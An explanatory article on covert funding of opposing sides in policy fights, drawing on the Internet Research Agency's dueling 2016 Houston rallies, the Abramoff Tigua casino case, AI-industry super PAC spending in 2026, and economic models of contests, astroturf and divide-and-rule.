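# Covertly Funding Both Sides of a Policy Fight

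## What counts as secretly funding both sides

Secretly funding both sides of a policy fight means paying for opposing campaigns while hiding that the money comes from a single source. People accuse states, companies and lobbyists of this fairly often, but proven cases are less common, partly because accusers use "both sides" for several different practices.

In a small, well-documented case, the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake social media accounts, promoted two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas. On 21 May 2016, one crowd gathered outside the Islamic Da'wah Center to protest against Islam, and another faced them to oppose the protest. The company operated both of the Facebook pages that had advertised the rallies for the same place and hour. The second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election put the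 total cost of promoting the two events at $200. The committee's chairman released the advertisements at a hearing almost a year and a half after the rallies, as The Texas Tribune (2017) reported.

### The three conditions

Secretly funding both sides means that one principal funds activity on opposing sides of the same policy question and conceals its role from at least one of those sides or from the public. The principal is the person, firm or state that ultimately supplies the money and whose purposes the campaign serves.

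The 2016 Houston rallies qualify if "policy fight" is read a little loosely, since the place of Islam in Texas is a broader dispute than one over a bill or regulation. The Internet Research Agency paid for both sets of advertisements, and neither set mentioned the rival rally. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin later interviewed participants and local organisers. Hendrix (2021) reports in *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* that they found nobody on either side could verify who was running the pages.

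Whether a case counts depends largely on whether a single principal funded both sides. In 2001 and 2002, the lobbyist Jack Abramoff and his partner Michael Scanlon worked to close the Tigua tribe's casino in El Paso on behalf of another tribe that feared the competition, while soliciting the Tigua for money to reopen it. The Senate Indian Affairs Committee's *Gimme Five* (2006) is the official account. The Tigua knew nothing of the lobbyists' earlier work against them, but no single principal funded both sides, because two different clients were paying, each for its own purpose.

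A group can also support both the right and the left without supporting both sides of "the same question." The Internet Research Agency, for example, ran pages for gun-rights supporters and pages about police brutality, which are separate issues. Its Instagram accounts "pray4police" and "cop_block_us" come closer, at least judging by their names, because their audiences want opposite things on policing.

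Concealment can be partial. For example, a company might campaign openly against a bill while secretly paying a group that supports it. The concealment can also be legal, since American law lets many donors stay anonymous. Motive is not part of the definition. Outsiders can sometimes prove a payment but rarely what the payer hoped to get from it, so a definition based on intent would leave most cases undecided.

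### Practices that resemble it

The most familiar related practice is open hedging, in which a company gives to both candidates in a race, under its own name, so that whoever wins will take its calls. This differs from secretly funding both sides of a policy fight because the company doesn't hide its donations and usually wants the same thing from both candidates.

Astroturf is advocacy made to look like spontaneous public support while a hidden sponsor pays for it. The economists Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, define it more narrowly as a firm covertly subsidising a group that already shares its views, so that the group lobbies when it would otherwise have stayed quiet. They contrast this with the "bear hug", in which a firm openly pays a group to change its lobbying. A bear hug can therefore involve funding an opponent, but not secretly, whereas astroturf secretly funds only the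 firm's own side. In their model, both practices make lobbying less informative to the official being lobbied, so open funding can do harm too.

Fake accounts that all push the same position represent only one side, however many there are. In *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026), Model Republic described such a network in the AI debate. The network promoted the chipmaker Nvidia, defended its chief executive and attacked controls on chip exports. Model Republic traced it to an Israeli influence operation. Identifying the operator doesn't establish who hired it, since a firm of this kind may work for any client.

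Impersonating an opponent is harder to separate from two-sided funding. A false-flag account is a fake account that poses as a member of the side its operator opposes, often to make that side look stupid or dangerous. In *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the Tech Oversight Project summarised reporting on such accounts by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The anonymous accounts were reportedly tied to people connected with Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors and executives. The Tech Oversight Project is a critic of the industry, and its headline makes the stronger claim that the network itself is funding the calls for violence.

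Even if the accounts were exactly what that headline alleges, their operator would have given the other side nothing it could use. The Houston pages were also impersonations, run by Russians posing as Texans and as American Muslims, but their operators promoted a real event for each side, and people who sincerely supported each side came. A useful test for a fake opponent is therefore whether the money helped the opposing cause to act or only produced a caricature of it.

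Controlled opposition is an opposing group that its supposed adversary secretly funds or steers. It overlaps with two-sided funding when the adversary also pays for its own campaign on the same question. The difference is control. A funder can pay two hostile groups without directing either, and an adversary can steer a group through an infiltrator without paying it.

A charitable foundation may fund scholars or campaigners who disagree with one another because it wants a better debate about a policy. If it publishes its grants, the concealment condition isn't met. If it gives anonymously to two groups that are fighting each other, all three conditions are met even if it means well, because the groups and the officials who listen to them still don't know that the same donor is funding both sides.

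### Money for both parties

Backing both parties is different from backing both sides of a policy. The AI industry's spending on the 2026 US elections shows why people confuse the two. One online ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for fighting back against MAGA, President Trump's political movement. Another, in Texas, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced both ads to money from Leading the Future, whose donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future had disbursed roughly $52 million, including $20 million to an arm aimed at Democratic voters and $20 million to an arm aimed at Republicans.

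Leading the Future finances separate Democratic and Republican arms, so its donors were arguably funding both sides of the contest between the parties. On AI regulation, the issue they care about, they were funding only one side. The group opposes rules that it thinks would constrain innovation, and it supports candidates of either party who agree. Its rival, Public First Action, has taken $40 million from the AI company Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. It also finances separate Democratic and Republican arms.

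*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose political committee punished hostile candidates in 2024 and spent freely on friendly ones in both parties. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors in this election cycle and calls it an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their policies. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits".

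A rough test is whether two candidates funded by the same payer would vote the same way on the bill the payer cares about. If they would, the payer has funded one side, even if the candidates dislike each other.

This case still involves a milder form of concealment. The networks' arms have names like Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, and The Texas Tribune found that most of their ads in Texas did not mention AI, so voters could easily miss who was paying and why. The two networks are on opposing sides of AI policy, but their known donors are different. If one donor were secretly behind both, that would be a real case of two-sided funding. Public filings alone could not rule that out, because Public First Action does not have to name its donors.

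### Super PACs, 501(c)(4)s and vendors

That gap exists because American political money passes through several kinds of organisation with different disclosure rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money directly to candidates or parties. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute to super PACs, according to Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance. But the Congressional Research Service points out in *Super PACs in Federal Elections* that these reports do not necessarily reveal the original source of the money.

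A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit that generally need not name its donors to the public. It may take part in election campaigns as long as that is not its primary activity. This limit is blurry because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*, it is unclear how to measure campaign activity. The Joint Committee on Taxation, a body of the US Congress, suggests that donors' relative anonymity may explain why these groups have become much more active in campaigns in recent decades. "Dark money" is the common name for election spending whose sources stay hidden.

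A political consultant or vendor is a private company that makes ads, sends mail, phones voters and recruits people to speak. The newsletter Obsolete relayed reporting that a marketing agency had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about China's AI progress. The agency's client was Build American AI, the nonprofit sister of Leading the Future. Vendors sometimes also create the appearance of a movement. Scanlon's businesses included a consulting firm and several groups that the Senate Indian Affairs Committee listed as fictitious grassroots organisations, including Concerned Citizens Against Gaming Expansion.

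Money can pass from a donor to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, then to a super PAC, and then to a vendor. The super PAC's filings list the nonprofit as the donor. For instance, Koltai found $15.4 million from Public First Action in Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings, which do not show who gave Public First Action the money.

### Three grades of evidence

Because payers can hide in so many places, it matters how well a claim about them is supported. A claim is established if a court, an official inquiry or an admission by someone involved supports it. It is documented if journalists or researchers have published evidence for it, such as filings, leaked papers or account data. Otherwise it is alleged. An indictment counts as an allegation until there is a conviction or a guilty plea.

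Each grade applies to a single claim, not to the whole story. The Russian news outlet RBC estimated that the Internet Research Agency spent about $80,000 supporting 100 American activists. The Senate Intelligence Committee repeated the estimate in its report but credited it to RBC, so it still counts as journalists' evidence. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The payments are documented, but the claim that they broke disclosure rules is a watchdog's allegation.

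Allegations of covert funding come from both camps in the AI debate, but each describes a hidden sponsor paying for one side, which would not count as funding both sides even if true. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by billionaires from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by about a dozen conservative influencers against a bill on AI chips, and suggested that big technology companies may have paid for them. Similar wording is a reason to look for a payer, but it does not identify one.

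Many famous "both sides" stories meet only two of the three conditions, and some meet fewer.

| Case | One principal? | Opposing sides of one question? | Concealment? | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston rallies, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from both crowds | Established by the Senate Intelligence Committee |
| Tigua casino, 2001–02 | No, two paying clients | Yes | Yes, from the Tigua | Established by the Senate Indian Affairs Committee |
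| Each AI super PAC network, 2026 | Roughly: a few allied donors | No, one policy line | Partial | Documented by Koltai from official filings |
| False-flag accounts in the AI debate, 2026 | Unclear: tied to people around one network | No, one side is a pretence | Yes | Documented by journalists, as The Tech Oversight Project relays |
| Fake accounts defending Nvidia, 2026 | One operator traced | No | Yes | Documented by Model Republic |
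| Influencer posts against a chip bill | Not shown | No | Suspected | Alleged by Model Republic |

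## Why anyone would pay their own opponents

A company that pays both sides of a policy fight must want something other than a win for one side. If it gives a dollar to the campaign for a bill and another to the campaign against it, the two gifts should cancel out, and the company has spent two dollars without changing the bill's chances.

Six motives are plausible. The payer may want the conflict itself, a delay, influence over the terms of a compromise, or to make one side look extreme. It may be collecting fees from both camps, or buying information about them, perhaps including a secret that would embarrass them later. Economists have modelled several of these motives, but mostly for wars or for firms that pay a single lobby group, so applying their results to covert two-sided funding takes some extrapolation.

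### What the money does in a contest

A Tullock contest, a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is one way to check whether the money cancels out. Two sides spend effort to win a prize, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A side that spends 30 against 10 has a 75% chance of winning. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that in lobbying, the share can also represent where the policy lands between the two sides' preferred positions.

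Suppose one side has 100 at stake, the other has 25, and each unit of effort costs 1. Each side keeps spending until another unit would bring in less than it costs, which happens when the stronger side spends 16 and the weaker side spends 4. At that point, one more unit would raise the stronger side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, worth 1 on a stake of 100, and the weaker side's by about four points, worth 1 on a stake of 25. At these levels of spending, the stronger side wins 80% of the time.

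*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the general case, with any number of players and different costs. With two sides, the odds depend only on each side's stake divided by its cost per unit of effort (here 100 to 25, or four to one). A hidden payer who covers part of a side's costs therefore shifts the odds just as raising that side's stake would. The table applies this formula to several kinds of payer.

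| What the payer covers | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side wins | Payer spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0 |
| 50% of both sides' costs | 32 | 8 | 80% | 20 |
| 75% of the weaker side's costs | 25 | 25 | 50% | 18.75 |
| 93.75% of the weaker side's costs | 16 | 64 | 20% | 60 |
| 50% of the stronger side's costs and 87.5% of the weaker's | 50 | 50 | 50% | 68.75 |
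| 75% of the stronger side's costs | 22.1 | 1.4 | 94% | 16.6 |

Covering half of everyone's costs leaves the odds at 80 to 20, so the money cancels out in that respect, but it also doubles the amount of fighting.

A payer who wants uncertainty should fund only the weaker side. Spending 18.75 this way turns the stronger side's likely win into an even chance for each side. It also cuts the stronger side's average net gain from 64 (80 in expected winnings less 16 in effort) to 25.

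A payer who wants visible conflict has to fund both sides. If it keeps increasing its funding for the weaker side alone, the stronger side eventually starts to give up. The stronger side's effort peaks at 25, when the odds are even, and falls to 16 by the time the payer covers 93.75% of the weaker side's costs. To get 50 from each side, the payer must also cover some of the stronger side's costs. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) reaches a related result about contest design, that a rule that draws out the most effort may give the weaker player a head start.

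The model leaves out a lot. Corchón lists other rules for deciding who wins that would give different numbers, including some in which only the difference between the two sides' efforts matters. The payer in the table covers a percentage of whatever a side spends, but a real payer often gives a lump sum, which the group may use to replace money it would have raised anyway. In the model, each side also knows the other's stake, no other donors respond, and the quality of the arguments doesn't affect who wins.

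The biggest omission is probably the risk of exposure. Secrecy is free and permanent in the table, but in practice the payer needs intermediaries, who take a cut and may talk. A group that discovers where its money came from may return it and denounce the donor. The 18.75 is a bargain only if the expected cost of exposure is small.

### Paying for conflict or for delay

Some payers benefit from a fight whoever wins it. A state may want a rival country divided and distracted, and the Houston rallies fit that motive. Whether the money produces a fight depends on how the two sides react to each other. Baliga and Sjostrom (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, model two players who must each act like a hawk or a dove without knowing the other's intentions, while an outside extremist sends a public message. If one player's aggression makes the other more aggressive, a hawkish extremist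 can provoke both and make conflict more likely. If aggression makes the other player back down, the hawkish extremist can't manipulate the players.

Street protest and online politics plausibly belong to the first type, but a dispute over technical standards may not. Evidence of this motive would be roughly balanced support for both sides at about the same time, and indifference to the result. The payer has no reason to follow up with the officials who will decide the question.

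A payer who profits from the status quo gains from delaying a bill, even if the bill eventually passes. In Wolton's *Lobbying, Inside and Out* (2016), a bill that faces no public campaign always passes. A bill that faces one may fail even if its sponsor spends money defending it, and certainly fails if the sponsor gives up. So a payer can delay a bill by funding a weak opposition so that it can keep going.

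Research on civil wars suggests the same thing. According to *Conflict persistence and the role of third-party interventions*, fighting persists when neither party is different enough from the other to deter it, and outsiders who want peace should create differences between them, for instance in how effective their weapons are. A payer who wants stalemate would instead keep the sides evenly matched by funding whichever had fallen behind. The money would switch sides as fortunes changed and stop once the deadline had passed, a pattern that would be hard to attribute to an innocent donor.

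The best-known campaigns for delay backed only one side, though. *Merchants of Doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) recounts how the George C. Marshall Institute, an American think tank, blamed global warming on the sun in a 1989 paper. Its authors were not climate scientists, but the institute presented the paper at the White House, which helped stall the Bush administration's momentum on climate policy.

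An even split also has a longer-term advantage. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) imagines a governing elite that needs majority support for its policies but isn't sure which policies it will want next year. If the elite turns against a policy that 70% of the public supports, it has to shift 20 percentage points of opinion, compared with one point if 51% support it. Such an elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, and it does so faster when persuasion gets cheaper, including through AI.

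This result weakens when two opposed elites take turns in power. The rival can swing an evenly split public just as easily, so each elite may prefer to push opinion to a point that is hard for the other to reverse. The elites in Kunievsky's model also persuade the public directly instead of paying campaign groups. Still, the model shows why someone with no fixed view on the policy might support one side this year and the other next year.

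### How a hidden subsidy misleads an official

The payer may care less about the two sides than about the official listening to them. Lyon and Maxwell start by asking why an official would learn anything from lobbyists when they all want something.

The basic model has an official, an interest group and a firm. The firm's project will do either a little harm or a lot. The official thinks the two equally likely, but the group knows which is true. The official wants a rule as strict as the harm deserves. The firm would argue for the weakest possible rule either way, so the official ignores it.

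In a made-up example, low harm calls for a rule of strictness 2 and high harm for a rule of 4. An official who doesn't know the level of harm sets 3. A group that favors the firm always wants a rule 2 points laxer than the official does. In the model, a player's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and what that player wanted.

When harm is low, the group wants a rule of 0. Getting a rule of 2 instead of 4 cuts its loss from 16 to 4, so persuading the official is worth 12. When harm is high, the group wants a rule of 2, and getting that instead of 4 is worth only 4. If lobbying were free, the group would always claim that harm is low, and the official would stop listening. But if lobbying costs 6, the group gains from it only when harm is low, so the official can infer the level of harm from whether the group lobbies.

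Lobbying is informative because it is costly, and a covert subsidy removes part of that cost. Suppose the firm learns that harm is high. The group doesn't plan to lobby, because it would spend 6 to gain 4. A secret payment of just over 2 makes lobbying worthwhile. The official sees the group lobby, concludes that harm is low and sets a rule of 2 instead of 4. If the rule costs the firm the square of its strictness, the firm has saved 12 for a little more than 2. The group can be sincere about wanting a laxer rule, since the money only affects whether it lobbies. A more biased group needs a smaller payment.

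Officials know this happens, so Lyon and Maxwell let the official audit some share of lobbyists for hidden payments. In the example, the official would have to audit more than five in eight lobbyists to deter the firm. That share rises as the group gets cheaper to hire or the firm has more to lose.

If auditing that many is too expensive, the official tolerates some astroturf. The group then lobbies regardless of the truth, and the official goes back to the uninformed rule of 3 unless an audit catches the payment. Dishonest firms still gain, but a firm whose project is low-harm loses because it gets a stricter rule than it deserves.

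Most of the paper is about firms paying groups that agree with them, but Lyon and Maxwell note that a firm could also secretly pay a hostile group to stay quiet when it would normally protest, and that the same analysis would apply in reverse. They also consider two groups with opposite leanings. If the firm makes one group's lobbying uninformative, the official can turn to the other, so the firm may have to deal with both. This is about as close as the model comes to two-sided funding. The firm would only need both groups to lobby regardless of the facts, so that the official learned nothing from their lobbying, and neither group would have to change its views. An investigator could look for groups that suddenly start lobbying on matters they used to leave alone, just after they receive new money.

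### The bear hug and the limits of disclosure

In the bear hug, by contrast, the payment is open, and the firm makes the deal before it knows how harmful its project will be. The group agrees either always to lobby or never to lobby. The official can see the payment but can't infer the harm from it, because the firm didn't know the harm when it paid. The official is left with the average rule of 3.

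A firm would pay for a certain rule of 3 rather than face an even chance of 2 or 4 because strict rules hurt it disproportionately. If its costs equal the square of the rule, the gamble costs it 10 on average, while a certain 3 costs it 9, so the bear hug is a kind of insurance. Lyon and Maxwell's example is Shell, which gave environmental groups space in its educational materials after protests stopped it from disposing of the Brent Spar oil storage platform at sea.

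The arrangement has weaknesses. If the firm already knows the level of harm, its decision to pay reveals it. A general donation may go towards the group's other work. The two parties may also want to cancel the contract later, and this problem is worse when the group is sympathetic to the firm. If harm turns out to be low, both want the official to find out, so they have every reason to cancel. A hostile group would rather keep the average rule. Lyon and Maxwell therefore expect bear hugs with opponents to be more common than bear hugs with allies.

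They conclude that officials would be better off if firms had to disclose their spending on astroturf. Officials could then take lobbying at face value without paying for audits. This holds even where audits already deter astroturf, because the audits cost money. Congress considered such a requirement while drafting the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 and dropped it.

But they don't think disclosure would solve everything, because a bear hug is already public. A disclosure law also wouldn't affect a firm that regulates itself, cutting the worst possible harm just enough that the group no longer finds it worthwhile to lobby. This self-regulation reduces the harm but leaves the official uncertain.

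Disclosure would probably hurt a secret funder of both sides more than a firm with a single front group. Supporters of each campaign would learn that they shared a donor with their opponents, and either campaign might collapse.

### Making one side look extreme

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon add a second uncertainty to this kind of model, which is that the official may not know whether to trust the group. A moderate group lobbies only when the harm is serious, while a radical one lobbies every time. Making any policy also takes the official time and staff, so with enough doubt about the group, the official does nothing even when it lobbies, and a firm can aim to create that much doubt.

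In the example, the official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the group is radical. The firm then pays for an investigation and promises to publish the result. The investigation is rigged to label every radical group "radical", along with half of all moderate groups. The official knows this, so the verdict doesn't fool them. A "radical" verdict comes up in 55 of every 100 cases and is correct in only 10 of them, so it raises the official's estimate from 10% to about 18%. If the official would act at 10% but not at 18%, that verdict stops the policy.

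The firm is gambling, because in the other 45% of cases the investigation clears the group completely, and if the group then lobbies, the official sets the strictest rule. The gamble is worthwhile only when policymaking is costly. If making a rule cost nothing, more doubt would only soften the rule a little.

An investigation like this requires the firm to promise to publish bad news, a promise many firms would break. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon suggest that a think tank can do a similar job. The firm funds one that employs both respected scholars and advocates, so that outsiders can't tell whether it is moderate or radical. When this think tank and the environmental group lobby against each other, the official can't tell whom to believe and doesn't act. A think tank with a reputation for honesty would serve the firm less well. Unless the think tank creates enough doubt to stop the official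 from acting, the firm would be better off without it.

None of this involves paying an opponent, and the firm's investigation is public. But the same threshold gives a payer a reason to secretly fund the most extreme people on the other side. If officials can't tell which campaigners are typical, one loud radical makes all of them less credible. The reported false-flag accounts in the AI debate would fit this motive, although they only imitated opponents.

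Funding an opposing movement's radicals to discredit it works only if the audience is bad at telling radicals from moderates and holds the moderates responsible for the radicals. The second condition can fail, because a radical sometimes makes a moderate look reasonable, and the money then helps the payer's opponents. Evidence of the tactic would be money going to the least credible people in a movement, with messages more extreme than its leaders would approve and with the payer's own side quick to quote them.

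### Steering the compromise

A payer who expects some kind of bill to pass may care mostly about one clause in it. In Wolton's model, a decision-maker chooses how far a bill should go, from no change to the full change she would like, without knowing how strong its opponents are. If the opponents prove they can afford a serious public campaign, she may offer a milder bill to avoid the fight. If the bill's supporters prove they will help defend it, she goes further. Someone secretly funding both groups could, in principle, use them to move the bill in either direction until it went as far as the payer wanted.

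Too much money would defeat the payer's purpose. When campaigning is very cheap for the opponents, the decision-maker would have to give away nearly everything to keep them quiet, so she prefers to propose a big change and accept the fight. When campaigning is expensive even for strong opponents, they don't find it worthwhile to prove their strength. Wolton finds that opponents win concessions by showing their strength only when the cost is between these extremes, and a secret payer would have to hit that range without knowing exactly where it lies.

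A sign that one funder is secretly paying both sides is unexpected agreement between them, such as when two groups that fight over everything else support the same obscure exemption and neither can explain why its members would care about it. The AI super PAC networks openly do something similar when they back candidates of both parties.

### Fees, information and secrets

The simplest motive is an intermediary's wish to collect fees from both sides. Abramoff and Scanlon's work on the Tigua casino is an example, and an arms dealer who sells to both armies is in much the same business. This works as long as the clients can't compare notes and can't easily judge whether the work made any difference. It is also the easiest of the six motives to prove, because invoices record the fees and an investigator who has them doesn't need a theory about what the payer wanted.

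Information is a harder motive to detect. A large donor to a campaign group may get invited to strategy calls, see drafts and learn which politicians are wavering. That access is worth paying for only if the donor couldn't learn the same things from the group's newsletter. Abramoff and Scanlon had this kind of advantage over the Tigua, since they knew the campaign against the casino from the inside. Someone paying for information would probably make small, regular payments, ask for reports and avoid publicity.

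A group that has taken its enemy's money has something to hide, so the payer can also threaten to reveal the payment, or reveal it at a convenient moment. This works only if exposure would hurt the recipient more than the payer. A company that had funded its own critics would have to explain itself to its shareholders and allies, but a foreign intelligence service that had paid through several intermediaries could deny everything and might even welcome the scandal.

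### Divide and rule

Rulers have an older reason to take an interest in both camps: to stop them from joining forces. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, ask how a ruler who robs everyone can stay in power when the victims could remove him together. In their model, a revolt needs one group to propose it and another to agree. If the first group proposes one, the ruler taxes that group heavily and offers the proceeds to the second in return for its loyalty. The first group knows the second would accept, so it never proposes a revolt, and the ruler keeps robbing both.

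The ruler doesn't have to pay anyone as long as both groups believe he would. The strategy works better when he has money from elsewhere, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, and when the groups are too short-sighted to value life after his removal.

A company could be in a similar position if two movements that dislike each other both wanted to regulate it. It would gain from keeping them hostile to each other, and might fund each movement's campaign against the other. The comparison is loose, because the ruler's offer works only if people know about it, while a company would have to hide its payments. The theory also implies that there may be no payment for investigators to find where a promise is enough to keep two groups apart.

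### Why backing one side is usually the better buy

Most people who spend money on politics care who wins, and for them every dollar given to the other side hurts their own side's chances. In the contest above, a payer who wants the stronger side to win can raise its chances from 80% to 94% by spending 16.6. A payer who prefers the weaker side can give it an 80% chance by spending 60. Funding both sides until each makes an effort of 50 costs 68.75, more than either of those options, and leaves each side with a 50% chance.

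A payer can also divide its money among several groups on the same side. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator whose two subordinates face a single opponent. They find that if the opponent's costs are high enough relative to its stake, the coordinator can set the subordinates' incentives so that the opponent drops out.

Research on wars mostly treats one-sided support as the normal case. *Third-party intervention* (Potter and Scott, 2010) describes models in which the outsider subsidises an ally, including one in which the outsider isn't interested in peace. *The timing of third party intervention in social conflict* (2018) cites the political scientist Richard Betts's view that an outsider can end a war efficiently by picking a side and helping it win.

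Even a payer who wants a stalemate can often get one by funding only the weaker side, as the 18.75 in the table shows, because the stronger side will pay for its own campaign. A payer who wants an argument can usually have one without spending anything, because in most policy fights the opposition already exists and raises its own money.

Two-sided funding also increases the risk of exposure. If two recipients each have an independent one-in-ten chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 19%. Exposure is probably more damaging too, because the company's allies learn that it was paying for the campaign against them. If it had secretly funded only their side, they might be embarrassed but would still want the same bill.

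## Rival rallies run by a Russian troll farm

The Internet Research Agency avoided most of the expense of funding two real campaigns by inventing the organisers on both sides and letting real people campaign for free.

### A company with an American department

The agency was active from at least 2013. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government catering contracts, funded and directed it. The committee also found that the Russian government tasked and supported the agency's interference in the 2016 US election, and that President Putin's denial of any knowledge of Prigozhin's trolling operation was false. The Russian state was therefore the principal, and Prigozhin's companies were its intermediaries.

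Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the interference, charged the agency, two of those companies and 13 Russians in February 2018. The BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reprints the indictment in full. Prosecutors alleged that the companies paid the agency through about 14 bank accounts in the names of affiliates and labelled the payments as software support. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, but it covered a larger project that also targeted Russians and people in other countries.

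By one estimate, about 400 people worked at the agency in 2015, in 12-hour shifts. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments per shift. The agency had set up a department for American audiences by April 2014, and more than 80 people worked in it by July 2016. Two employees toured nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence.

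A former employee told the Russian news outlet Dozhd that the American department couldn't promote anything about Russia or Putin, because Americans don't normally talk about Russia. "Our task was to set Americans against their own government," the employee said.

### Followers first

The staff began by studying real American political groups online. According to the indictment, they tracked each group's size, how often it posted and how many comments its posts drew. Then they built imitations for opposing audiences. Their most active Facebook pages included Blacktivist, LGBT United and United Muslims of America, as well as Being Patriotic, Heart of Texas and Stop A.I. (short for "Stop All Invaders"), which focused on illegal immigration. About 3.3 million Facebook users followed the agency's pages.

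Most posts contained no call to action. Researchers who advised the Senate committee said that a page would first appeal to its audience's pride in things like heritage or veterans, then post material meant to outrage the same people. The committee reprinted six posts from the Army of Jesus page, all from the two weeks before the election. Five were devotional, and the sixth claimed that Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. The page had more than 216,000 followers by the time Facebook took it down.

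On Twitter, the agency also relied on strangers to make new accounts look real. *Engaging with others*, a peer-reviewed study of the agency's English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017, finds that its accounts interacted with outsiders in a three-phase cycle and concludes that this contact was key to introducing new accounts.

In spring 2015, the agency tried to gather a crowd in New York by offering free hot dogs. According to RBC, enough Americans showed interest that the staff began using Facebook's events feature much more. Facebook later identified at least 130 events promoted by 13 of the agency's pages. About 62,500 users had said they would attend one, though not all of them necessarily went.

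### Houston, 21 May 2016

Texas Public Radio (2018) reported that Heart of Texas posted photos of wildflowers and a truck flying a giant state flag, along with memes opposing immigration and discussing the "economic grounds for Texas secession". The page eventually had more than 250,000 followers, and United Muslims of America had more than 325,000, though both may have had fewer in May 2016.

The rallies concerned a new library at the Islamic Da'wah Center in downtown Houston. Heart of Texas announced a "Stop Islamization of Texas" protest there for noon on 21 May. In an opinion piece days after the rally, Burke and Carroll, who ran the Texas branches of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, wrote that the group had used its notice to warn of Muslim "ghettos" and complain about tax money spent on Islam instead of on veterans. But the library had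 received no tax money, and the center's main funder was its founder, the basketball star Hakeem Olajuwon. Someone in the group's online discussion wrote, "Need to blow this place up."

Soon afterwards, United Muslims of America announced its own rally, "Save Islamic Knowledge", for the same place and time, according to a 2017 Houston Press article. Days before the event, a supposed Heart of Texas spokesman emailed the paper to ask what the point of the center was in a mostly Christian city. Burke and Carroll had good reason to look closely at Heart of Texas but still took it for a fringe movement of real Texans.

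*Russia's social media efforts in 2016 were not just false but inflammatory* (Kruzel, 2017) reports that nearly 15,000 people saw the ads for the two rallies. The total cost was about $200, or a little over a cent per person, not counting the wages of the staff who had built up the two pages. The Texas Tribune reported that Facebook's general counsel told senators the ads had most likely gone to different audiences, which would help explain why neither side noticed the other's organiser.

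The protest against the center drew 10 to 12 people, or roughly one for every 20,000 followers Heart of Texas eventually had. Estimates of the counter-protest's size vary more. A Houston Press reporter at the scene counted about 50 people, and a later article in the paper gave 60. People who spoke to the University of Texas researchers put it as high as 100. David Michael Smith of the Houston Socialist Movement, who had helped bring out the counter-protesters, told the TV station KHOU that there were about 135.

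The protesters carried Confederate flags. Heart of Texas had encouraged its followers to bring legal firearms, and one had an AR-15 rifle. Another, Ken Reed, wore a "White Lives Matter" T-shirt and told a reporter that an influx of Islam threatened Texas. The counter-protesters across the street included a Methodist minister, a doctoral student in religion and Ramon Mejia, a Muslim convert and former Marine from Dallas. The two groups shouted at each other, but the police kept them apart and nobody reported any violence. The shouting seems to have stopped only once, when a woman with a bullhorn asked for respect for the veterans among the counter-protesters, and a man in a "White Lives Matter" shirt thanked them for their service.

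Nobody from Heart of Texas came, and at least one puzzled attendee mentioned this to a journalist. The Islamic center also stayed away. About Islam's *Texans Rally to Support Islamic Center* quotes its lawyer, Faisal Shah, who said that a counter-protest would have given the hate group the bigger audience it wanted and put people in danger. The agency was using a Muslim name to advertise a rally that the center had decided against.

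### How many would have come anyway

Hendrix summarises a study by University of Texas researchers, who used Facebook advertising data and interviews with 14 people, including counter-protesters, local organisers and journalists. They couldn't interview anyone who protested against the center, so they have much better evidence about the counter-protesters than about the protesters.

Their interviewees said that local activists had organised the counter-protest in response to the Heart of Texas page, using existing networks. If so, the United Muslims page may have added very few people, and the agency got its second crowd mostly by provoking people with its first rally. The interviewees have a reason to prefer this version, since it makes them look less like dupes. But it fits the size of the crowd and Smith's account of getting people of different faiths out to oppose the protest. Brad Limov,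 one of the researchers, told Hendrix that the contrast between the two turnouts suggests that social media appeals, even from a page with 250,000 likes, are not enough to get people to act.

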